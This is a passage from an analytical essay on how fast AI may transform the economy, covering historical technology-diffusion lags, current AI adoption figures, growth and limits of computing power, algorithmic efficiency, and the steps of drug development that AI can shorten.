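Few countries recorded when they first used each technology, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer the date from how much of it they used later, such as the number of telephones or the amount of electricity. In their model, use rises steeply at first, because each new version of the technology adds a lot, and then bends towards a steadier trend. A country that starts later reaches this bend later, so the shape of its curve indicates when it started, while the height also depends on how intensively the country uses the technology.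 The method gave precise and plausible dates for two thirds of the 1,278 country-technology pairs that had enough data.

The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI in the United States because it covers the whole world, including many poor countries that were decades behind the leaders. In Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft, the average was 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39. Newer technologies have arrived faster than older ones throughout the two centuries, which is a more useful finding than the average. The acceleration therefore began long before the internet.

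Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, have since extended the data in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies, including renewable energy and recent digital technologies, in 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years, which falls from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. Some of that fall may be an illusion, because countries that will adopt a technology from 2005 forty years late are not yet in the data. The fall is still too large to dismiss, and it began well before 2000.

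A country can adopt a technology early without using it heavily. Fink and colleagues find that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted only 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones. Electrification also had a third stage, in which factories reorganised work. American manufacturers first used electric motors in about 1883 and got half their driving power from them by 1919. They rebuilt their factories around the motors mostly in the 1920s, which is when productivity took off.

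### How far AI has got

Initial adoption of AI has been extremely fast. In October 2025, less than three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI said that 800 million people were using it every week. According to *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), 40 per cent of employees in the United States used AI at work in 2025, twice the share two years before, and the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two.

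That comparison comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since 2024. In August 2025 about 55 per cent of them used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. At a similar stage, three years after the first mass-market product, about 20 per cent used the PC and 30 per cent used the internet. However, the economists found in 2024 that AI had spread at work only about as fast as the PC had. Much of AI's lead therefore comes from use at home, where people can try a chatbot for free but a family had to spend thousands of dollars on a PC.

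The 40 per cent figure comes from a Gallup poll that counted anyone who used AI at work at least a few times a year. Only 8 per cent used it daily. Bick and his colleagues estimated that Americans used generative AI for nearly 6 per cent of their working hours in August 2025, up from about 4 per cent the previous November.

Official surveys of firms gave lower figures than the polls of employees. In the summer of 2025, just over 9 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, compared with under 4 per cent in autumn 2023. When the bureau later asked about use in any part of the business, about one in six said they used it. In the European Union, 20 per cent of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. Use has almost certainly grown since, as the models have become far more capable, but a large gap between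 trying AI and relying on it is unlikely to have closed in a year.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of measure matters. Since Zvi Griliches studied the spread of hybrid corn in 1957, economists have often described adoption with an S-shaped curve:

share at time t = m / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here m is the final share, a sets the date and b is the speed. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the final share takes about 4.4/b years. If everyone eventually adopts, the figures for electric motors in 1899 and 1929 give a b of 0.14, or about 31 years, and those for AI use among American employees in 2023 and 2025 give 0.49, or nine years. At that speed, 90 per cent of employees would be using AI by about 2030, and AI would be spreading more than three times as fast as electricity did. But the electrical figures measure the share of factories' driving power that came from motors, whereas the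 AI figures count an employee as a user even if they ask a chatbot only one question every few months.

Reorganisation is the hardest stage to measure. A company that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is at about the same stage as the Taftville mill in 1895. Appel and colleagues looked at businesses that connect Anthropic's model, Claude, directly to their own software. In 77 per cent of these uses, the business handed over a task to be done more or less automatically, compared with about half of uses in the ordinary chat service. This looks like the beginning of redesigned work, although much of it is programming, and the customers of one AI company are not typical firms. Appel and colleagues also found that complex tasks require a lot of background information. In many firms that information is scattered or was never written down, so some will need to spend heavily on their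 data and organisation before they can hand over such tasks.

### Do people and organisations set the pace?

The best-known argument that AI will follow the older pattern is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool which people adopt at a human pace, and that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption trails invention by decades. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Such failures are common, so hospitals have good reason to go slowly. "Normal" doesn't mean trivial, since Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal too. It doesn't mean predictable either, as they explained in *A guide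 to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) to readers who had taken it that way.

In the latest version of this argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede more to the other side. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes more than progress in AI's abilities will. They see a widening gap between tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their test, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents.

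They also criticise people who point to a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials delay new medicines, they say, the next question is how to make trials faster. Their position is therefore less of a prediction than it first appears, because a bottleneck might not last if people set out to remove it.

Kapoor and colleagues count the heads of AI companies among their opponents, who expect superintelligence to remove all such obstacles, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose essay lists obstacles of its own. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues mainly about how long the obstacles will last.

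A large survey of AI researchers gives little evidence about how long AI will take to spread, despite a 69-year gap between two of its forecasts. The median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which cites the survey, treats the second date as including the time it takes to put the machines to work. But respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The gap may mostly show that people answer differently when asked about jobs instead of tasks.

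### Can AI install itself?

The main reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI lacks some of the features that slowed the spread of earlier technologies. A user needs no boiler, wiring or new building. Appel and colleagues say AI has been adopted rapidly partly because it runs on computers, phones and networks people already have, and because anyone who can type or speak can use it. AI is also improving much faster than the steam engine did between 1800 and 1830. Most of the new hardware is in data centres, which the AI companies build and pay for, but robots and automated laboratories need new hardware elsewhere.

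AI might also help firms adopt it. Economists have long held that educated workers speed up adoption because they work out what a new machine is good for. Appel and colleagues credit Anton Korinek, an organiser of the economists' statement, with the observation that AI could now fill that role itself. It could write software to connect a firm's old systems, organise its records and train its staff. This could make a real difference if the shortage of adaptable workers helps explain why Britain gained less from electricity than the United States did.

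AI would not have helped much with the other cause of electricity's delay. Factory owners in 1901 could get excellent advice from motor salesmen, but they held back because their existing factories worked. Today's equivalents of those factories are a firm's existing software, contracts, job descriptions and chains of approval. AI can make some of these cheap to replace, especially software. It can't decide who is legally responsible when a machine misreads a scan, or persuade department heads to close their own departments. New firms can avoid many of these problems by organising around AI from the start, as the builders of new factories did with motors in the 1920s, but they need time to grow and take customers from established firms.

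Better evidence could settle much of this. If AI helps firms adopt it, those that start using it in 2027 should reach heavy use sooner than those that started in 2024, and small firms without technical staff should catch up with large ones. This pattern wouldn't be conclusive, because late starters also get better models. A trial could separate the two effects by randomly assigning some firms an AI agent to help them reorganise, and giving the rest the same model for ordinary work only. Comparing old and new firms in the same industry would also help. Both can buy the same models, so if the new firms pull far ahead, organisation is holding the old ones back.

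Software companies should be among the first to adopt AI, because they face little regulation, already work on computers, and have staff who know how to use the tools. If established software companies need ten years to reorganise around AI, hospitals and builders will probably need longer.

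## How abundant is computing power becoming?

AI companies use compute to train models, to run the finished models for users, and to test research ideas, usually by training many smaller models that differ in one respect and comparing them. The world's supply of compute grows by a factor of about two and a half each year, but the companies still can't get as much as they want.

Hassabis calls compute the main bottleneck in AI research, and the need to test ideas helps explain why. A researcher may come up with an idea in an afternoon, but many ideas prove useful only in large models, so testing them can take a lot of compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a change to a model's design makes a small training run only 1.1 times as efficient, but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient.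 A lab that tried the change only on small models would probably drop it.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, now produce ideas and code cheaply, so there is even more to test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97 per cent, using about $18,000 of compute. But their method did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, and experiments at that size cost far more.

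### How fast the supply is growing

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

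The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent on a long task has to keep a lot of text in memory, so its speed depends on the chips' memory and the links between chips as well as on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Epoch's measure of agent capacity takes all three into account.

Leading AI companies' use of compute is also growing faster than the total supply. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. The companies can keep this up only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks the top labs probably use less than half of all AI compute, so they can do so for a few more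 years, but after that they can grow only as fast as chip production does.

Demand is growing too, and Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is likely soon if present trends continue, especially for agents working on long tasks. The best models would become more expensive, and everyday users would move to smaller ones. Those smaller models would still improve, because the cost of running a model of a given ability has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability, according to Epoch AI. Compute is becoming abundant for work that last year's models could do, but it remains scarce for work that only the newest models can do.

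### How much comes from better algorithms

A better algorithm gets more out of the same chips. To measure this effect, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is the number of arithmetic operations in its training, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

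The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The estimate is four based on one Llama family and 20 based on another, and the full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. If the central figure is right, algorithms have recently mattered more than chips. The two gains multiply, as *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out, so 2.5 times the chips and six times the efficiency are equivalent to 15 times the previous year's compute.

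Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithms. He says Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable at the time. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about five times that many in 2025. Newer models have therefore beaten Grok 4 with less than a fifth of the compute, which is good evidence for Kaplan's view, although Anthropic's largest models may have used more because his figure covers only "most" of them.

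Part of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心, reports Kaplan's figures for three successive Claude Sonnet models from 2024 and 2025. All three were equally good at predicting text before this stage, but afterwards they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's index of capability.

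By a rough estimate, a single training run now needs only a small share of a company's compute. An Nvidia H100 chip, working at 40 per cent of its top speed, would take about 70 million hours to do 10^26 operations. At $3 an hour that costs about $200 million, or 2 per cent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. Most of the money must go on other things, such as running models for customers and trying out ideas. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data all need it. The split between algorithms and compute is therefore partly artificial, since labs would probably find better algorithms more slowly if the supply of chips stopped growing.

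### Could it grow like this for ten years?

If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows about 9,500-fold in ten years (2.5^10). At the start of 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If chips became no more efficient, a 9,500-fold increase would take 95,000 gigawatts, well over twenty times as much electricity as the world now generates.

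If chips do 40 per cent more work per watt every year, which is close to their recent pace, they will be 29 times as efficient after ten years. Electricity use would then have to rise about 330-fold instead of 9,500-fold. AI would need about 3,300 gigawatts, nearly all the electricity the world generates today.

The same calculation can be done for money. Epoch AI puts investment in AI at close to $1 trillion a year. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and computing per dollar improves by 40 per cent a year, the annual bill after ten years would be about $330 trillion, almost three times the world's present output. If the world economy grew to eleven times its present size, as Hassabis's claim literally implies, the bill would be only a quarter of output, but this assumes the growth that the compute is supposed to bring about. The bill would reach $10 trillion a year in about four years, so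 2.5-fold annual growth looks possible for a few more years but not for ten, unless AI makes chips and power stations much cheaper to build.

AI's computing power would still grow enormously if its electricity use grew more slowly. Suppose electricity use rises only fourfold every five years, from 10 gigawatts to 160 over the decade. With the same gains in efficiency, computing power would rise about 22-fold in the first five years, compared with almost 100-fold at the present rate. After ten years it would be about 460 times what it is now, or about a twentieth of the simple projection.

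Anthropic thinks that power grid expansion, chip production or the capacity of the links between chips could come to limit AI's progress. A data centre can't run its chips until it's connected to the grid, and new power lines and power stations often take years to build.

Making an AI chip includes packaging, the step that joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory. Epoch AI found that packaging and memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited the production of AI chips in 2025. Manufacturers can relieve a shortage like this by building more plants, but that takes a few years, and another part may then become scarce.

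Money may run short sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors, who will want to see AI earn enough to repay them.

Companies may also choose to slow down. 机器之心 reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and on making models behave as intended. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that labs would not cross until they can monitor their models well enough. Such limits could matter a great deal over a decade, though a six-week delay hardly would.

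### What ten times the compute buys

Altman's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources has some support in the equation that Ho and colleagues used. With algorithms held fixed, ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39, to a model's capability. By comparison, capability rose by 0.56 from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. A decade of growth in compute, a factor of 9,500, would add about 1.5. The best models had been improving by 0.55 a year, so that growth alone would bring less than three years' progress at that rate. Better algorithms would have to supply the rest of the decade's progress.

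A small step on this scale can still make a large practical difference. Ho and colleagues found that the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people, grows exponentially with the model's capability. By their formula, ten times the compute allows tasks about four times as long. This gives some support to Altman's argument that each equal step in intelligence is worth more than the one before. But the formula is based on past models and mostly on software tasks, and a model that can complete tasks four times as long won't necessarily make four times as many discoveries.

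A company could instead use the extra compute to run ten times as many copies of the same model. This works well for separate jobs, such as answering ten times as many customers. It works less well in research, because copies of one model tend to have similar ideas, so many will repeat each other's work. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, which leaves harder ones for any copies added later.

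### Answers that a computer can check

Extra attempts help most when a computer can check which ones succeeded. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model as much as possible. The new model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, while automatic tests check that the program still works. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

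Every attempt in that test takes place inside a computer, so more compute means more attempts. The same is true of mathematical proofs written in a language that a program can check, and of much AI research, where the experiment is a training run. People at AI companies therefore see some of the fastest progress in their own work, which may lead them to expect too much of other fields.

Drugs are different because nobody knows enough about the human body to calculate what a new molecule will do in it. Someone has to make the molecule and test it on cells, then on animals and people. Robots have a similar problem with wet cloth, worn screws and anything else whose behaviour depends on friction and wear. Engineers can simulate these things, but the simulation will be wrong wherever their measurements of real objects are wrong or missing.

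Compute can still extract a great deal from existing measurements. The best example is AlphaFold, which learned from decades of laboratory results. Few other parts of biology have a dataset as large and consistent, and building one takes laboratory time.

Compute can also help researchers choose what to measure. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules a month, and one of them usually works. If an AI model picks better candidates, 20 might work, a twentyfold gain with no extra tests. But even a perfect model that had searched billions of molecules could not raise the number above 100 a month unless the laboratory ran more tests.

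## Which steps of drug development can computing shorten?

Computing can shorten the early steps of drug development, when researchers choose what a drug should act on and design a molecule that acts on it. Developing a typical drug takes about 13 years, and the gains that companies report at the early steps would cut that by two to three and a half years. Trials in people take most of the remaining time, and their pace depends largely on the patients and their diseases. AI could help more by picking drugs that are less likely to fail, but there is much less evidence that it does this.

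### From target to approval

A drug usually works by binding to a protein and changing what that protein does. Researchers choose this protein, the drug's target, because genetic or biochemical evidence links it to a disease. They then look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target at all, often by having robots test a large collection. Chemists modify the best hits over many rounds to make a molecule that binds tightly, does not affect other proteins and lasts long enough in the body to work. If they succeed, they test this molecule, now called a candidate, for safety in cells and animals.

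Trials in people come next. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests for the first signs of benefit in a few hundred patients, and phase 3 is meant to prove the benefit in many more. Finally, a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) uses data from 2000 to 2018 to estimate how long each stage of drug development takes, what it costs and how many drugs get through it. Its figures leave out most of the search for a candidate drug, so the first row of the table comes from *DrugGym*, a paper on simulating that search.

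| Stage | Average time until the next stage | Direct cost per drug | Share that go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a candidate | over 4.5 years | $13.5 million | 50% |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2.6 years | $11.8 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 1.4 years | $7.1 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 2.3 years | $21.0 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 2.2 years | $89.3 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 1.4 years | $2.6 million | 88% |

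Companies often start one phase before the previous one has finished, so the phases last longer than these times suggest. The stages from laboratory and animal tests to approval add up to nearly ten years, almost six of them in trials. Only 8.5 per cent of the candidates that enter laboratory and animal tests reach the market. A drug is more likely to fail in phase 2 than in any other trial phase, because phase 2 is the first real test of whether the drug helps patients.

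Early laboratory and animal work costs little for any one drug but a lot overall. A company spends $173 million directly on a successful drug, including studies after approval, and only 7 per cent of that goes on this stage. Sertkaya and colleagues then add the cost of the drugs that fail, which brings the total to $516 million. Adding the return investors expect on money tied up for years brings it to $879 million. Early work accounts for 40 per cent of that final figure, because a company pays for about twelve candidates at this stage for each one that succeeds, and waits longest to get this money back. The share is approximate, since Sertkaya and colleagues inferred the cost of the stage from a ratio in an older study, but faster early work could still save a lot of money even where it saves little time.

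### Choosing a target and predicting its shape

AI systems have begun to suggest what a drug should treat. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) describes Robin, a system that identified the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Existing drugs are attractive candidates because doctors already know a good deal about their safety. But this was a single demonstration without a comparison group, so it can't show whether Robin chooses better than a good team of biologists.

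Once researchers have a target, knowing its shape helps chemists design a molecule to fit it. According to Fortune (2025), AlphaFold learned from a database of protein sequences and known structures, together with information about which sequences seem to evolve together. This evolutionary information helps show which parts of a protein touch, because touching parts tend to change together. If a mutation makes one part bulkier, a second mutation may shrink its neighbour and keep the fit. AlphaFold combines many such clues to predict the protein's three-dimensional shape and gives a confidence score for each part. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with drug molecules and DNA.

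Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measured what biologists did with AlphaFold's predictions. They compared proteins that had no solved structure with proteins whose structures laboratories had already solved, for which AlphaFold added little. After the release, basic research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to the others, and by 2024 the difference had reached 35 to 40 per cent. But they detected no rise in laboratory tests of possible drugs against the unsolved proteins. That result is imprecise, and companies keep many such tests secret.

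Still, the difference makes sense, because a company can't tell from a protein's shape what the protein does in a disease, or whether blocking it would help anyone. Biologists have to work that out in cells and animals, and they had published far less about the unsolved proteins to begin with. Companies also have plenty of other targets to try. As many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable, and FDA-approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them.

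The evidence on laboratories that solve protein structures by experiment seems contradictory. Google DeepMind (2025) cites a finding that researchers who use AlphaFold submit over 40 per cent more novel structures, and that these tend to be less like known ones. The Innovation Growth Lab produced this finding with Google DeepMind's support but kept control of the analysis. The finding shows only an association, and Hill and Stein cite evidence that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

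*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) avoids that problem by comparing proteins instead of researchers. Laboratories deposited 41 per cent more structures for proteins that AlphaFold predicted well, but the increase came from further work on proteins they had already studied, and first structures of new proteins did not increase. Hill and Stein found that the total number of new structures hardly changed. These results can both be right if laboratories shifted their effort towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts well without doing much more work overall.

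### Designing and making the molecule

The next task is to predict which molecules will bind to the target, and how strongly. Atomwise's AtomNet system does this with neural networks of a kind best known for image recognition. They score how well a molecule is likely to bind from the arrangement of atoms where it would sit in the protein. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes a test on 318 targets, mostly in university laboratories. AtomNet found molecules that worked at low concentrations for about 60 per cent of the targets, and the laboratories had to make and test an average of only 85 molecules per target.

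Ordinary screening usually has a much lower hit rate. *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data for drug discovery* cites one screen in which 51 of 284,220 compounds were active, and suggests that the typical rate is at most 1 per cent and more likely 0.1 per cent or less. At 0.1 per cent, 85 random molecules have an 8 per cent chance of including at least one hit, so AtomNet did far better than random selection. At 1 per cent, the chance is 57 per cent, which is about what AtomNet achieved. The lower rate is more plausible, because many of the targets were difficult and the molecules were unlike known ones. Testing a control group of random molecules on the same targets would have shown how much better AtomNet was than random selection.

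Generative models trained on large collections of known molecules propose ones that nobody has made before. Other programs score each proposal for binding, likely side effects and ease of manufacture. Chemists then make the most promising molecules, test them and feed the results back into the models.

The best-known figures on the time saved come from Insilico Medicine, which designs drugs with AI. It reports that its programmes from 2021 to 2024 took an average of 12 to 18 months to reach a drug candidate, compared with the 2.5 to 4 years it gives for traditional methods. Its chemists made about 70 molecules per programme on average, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico Medicine provides benchmark timelines from its 22 AI-designed drug candidates*.

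This record is useful, but the comparison is loose. Insilico chose its own projects and compares them with an industry average, which it doesn't always state the same way. In an April announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) put the ordinary time at 4.5 years. Depending on which of these figures is used, the company is between 1.7 and 4.5 times faster than usual. Its average also covers only programmes that produced a candidate, and about half of ordinary programmes never do. If AI sped up the successful searches without reducing the number that fail, these figures would not show it.

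Other reported gains are smaller or harder to interpret. Roche says AI helped it develop a cancer drug candidate 25 per cent faster than conventional methods, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 people in the industry and found savings of "as much as 70%" in time and cost before trials, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development*. That figure is an upper limit and relies on the respondents' own accounts.

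### Laboratories that run themselves

Better designs are of little use if chemists can't make and test them quickly. King, Peter and Courtney, in an essay for the OECD, point out that people occupy expensive laboratory space for only about a quarter of the week. Robots that worked day and night could therefore do up to four times as much with the same equipment, even if they worked no faster than people. The difficulty is often as mundane as weighing out a few milligrams of a chemical, which robots struggle to do because many chemicals are sticky.

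Automation also helps when software chooses the experiments. Eve, a robot that King and colleagues describe, begins by testing compounds from a library. It then fits a formula relating each compound's structure to its effect, uses that to choose what to test next, and updates the formula with the results. In most circumstances, this approach took less time and used fewer compounds than testing the whole library.

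Scientific American reports a much larger gain at the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots make and test new materials at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But the A-Lab had to correct a 2023 paper in *Nature* that reported dozens of new materials, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new. In biology, OpenAI connected an AI agent to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. After more than 36,000 different reactions, the agent cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 per cent compared with a published benchmark. The method used no living cells, so the agent didn't have to wait for any to grow, but most drug tests do require waiting.

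### A drug that takes 13 years

Suppose a drug spends five years in discovery and animal tests, seven in trials and one in review. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, that stage takes six months and the total falls from 13 years to 8.5, which makes development about 1.5 times faster.

Speeding up the first stage more than tenfold saves little additional time. Even if the whole stage became a thousand times faster, to match the efficiency gain Hassabis hopes for, the drug would still take just over eight years. Making the entire process ten times faster would mean finishing in 1.3 years, but the review alone takes a year.

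A tenfold speed-up is also generous for the first stage, because that stage includes animal tests, and a study that gives rats a drug for six months takes at least six months. If AI saves two years, roughly the difference between Insilico's times and the traditional ones it first cited, the total falls to 11 years, a speed-up of 1.2 times. With the survey's maximum saving of 70 per cent, the total falls to 9.5 years, a speed-up of 1.4 times.

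### Time per drug and drugs per year

The number of new drugs each year can rise much faster than that, because it depends on how many projects run at once and how many succeed. Suppose 400 drugs enter phase 1 every year. At the success rates in the table, 241 go on to phase 2, 86 go on to phase 3, and 50 are approved. If better targets doubled the share that pass phase 2, from 36 to 72 per cent, 100 would be approved. Each would still take 13 years, and the extra drugs would not reach patients until nearly six years after the first improved phase 2 trials began.

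Companies could also reach 100 approvals a year if a faster search let them send 800 drugs into phase 1 instead of 400. But they would then need twice as many trials at every phase. With the average trial sizes from Sertkaya and colleagues, those trials would need roughly 635,000 people a year, compared with 480,000 if the success rate in phase 2 doubled instead.

Doubling success in phase 2 would also save more money than making the laboratory and animal stage ten times cheaper. By the same figures, it would save about $148 million per approved drug, compared with about $125 million, counting failures but not the cost of capital. Shaywitz (2026), in *AI in Drug R&D*, reports a similar result from an article he wrote with the chemist Andreas Bender and others. They modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success across drug development, and better success around phase 2 helped most.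 Much AI work nevertheless goes into finding molecules that bind to a target, because data on binding are plentiful. Databases already hold more than a million molecules with some biological activity, but only a few thousand drugs are on the market.

People with an untreated disease might also get a drug sooner if fewer candidates failed, even if each drug took as long to develop as before. When companies try one candidate after another, each failure can add years to the wait.

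### Eroom's law

Drug research became less productive for decades even as its tools improved. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards, because Moore's law describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* puts the total fall at about 80-fold.

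Nearly every laboratory tool improved over the same decades. Scannell and Bosley (2016) note in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a chemist in the 1990s could make perhaps 800 times as many molecules a year as before, that DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and that the cost of screening a collection of molecules fell tenfold. Yet candidates were more likely to fail in trials than in the 1970s. The number of drugs per dollar stopped falling around 2010, but Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that it has not clearly risen since.

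Part of the explanation is commercial and regulatory. A new drug has to be better than all the good older drugs, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have asked for more evidence since the thalidomide disaster, and companies with high profits spent freely. But Scannell particularly emphasizes what he calls predictive validity, which is how closely a laboratory test's ranking of molecules matches their ranking in patients. Most drugs that fail in people had worked well in cells and mice.

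A simplified version of Scannell and Bosley's model shows why this matters so much. Suppose each molecule has a score in the laboratory and a true value in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is ρ. If a company tests N molecules and picks the one with the best score, its expected value in patients is

E = ρ × m(N)

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard bell curve. This grows slowly, from 3.24 for a thousand draws to 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.38 for a hundred thousand.

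| Molecules tested | Value of the best pick if ρ = 0.4 | Value of the best pick if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 100,000 | 1.75 | 2.19 |

The values are in standard deviations above the average molecule. A company that tests 1,000 molecules with the better test does better than one that tests 10,000 with the worse test. The second company would have to test more than 20,000 to catch up. Scannell and Bosley's full model calculates the chance of finding one of the rare molecules that would succeed in patients. In that model, raising the correlation by 0.1 can make up for screening a tenth, or even a hundredth, as many molecules.

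They also suggest why the average test may have got worse. Good tests lead to good drugs, which leave less reason to keep working on the disease. In the early 1970s, chemists looking for drugs against stomach ulcers could measure acid production in live animals while watching for side effects, and they found drugs that worked. Researchers today are left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal tests are poor guides. This is a good explanation of how laboratories could become so much more efficient while the industry did not, but it is hard to test. Molecules that do badly in the laboratory rarely reach patients, so nobody finds out whether they would have worked.

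### Can AI make the predictions better?

A model trained on data from a poor test will repeat the test's mistakes. Scannell told Lubroth that feeding AI data from such tests "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". But his argument also implies that even a small improvement in prediction would be worth a great deal.

Greka (2026) argues in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* that the main problem is predicting how human cells respond to the causes of a disease, and that AI that could do this would greatly improve the choice of targets. Another proposal is to combine computer models with organ chips, small devices in which living human cells imitate part of an organ. Scannell is open to such work, and speaks well of companies that start from human data and of one that uses AI to predict drug toxicity.

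The disagreement is mostly about whether the necessary data exist. Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, thinks they don't. Shaywitz reports her saying that collections of hundreds of millions of cells cover relatively few cell types and few ways of disturbing them. AlphaFold had an easier problem because proteins fold in much the same way in every species, so a bacterium's proteins can help predict a person's. Researchers can't use data from other species in this way for Alzheimer's disease. Koller also notes that about a quarter of the drug programmes under way in 2024, counted by drug and target, were aimed at just 37 targets. This suggests that companies lack targets they trust more than they lack molecules.

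Companies also have a weak incentive to fix the problem. If one company pays for a better model of a disease, its rivals can see which target it chose as soon as it publishes early trial results, and can then make their own drugs against that target. Public funders or groups of companies may therefore have to pay for much of the work.

If AI improves the choice of drugs, the first clear evidence should be a higher success rate in phase 2. But researchers who choose a target at the end of 2026 are unlikely to have phase 2 results before the early or mid-2030s, even if they find a candidate as quickly as Insilico does.

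## How have drugs designed with AI done in human trials?

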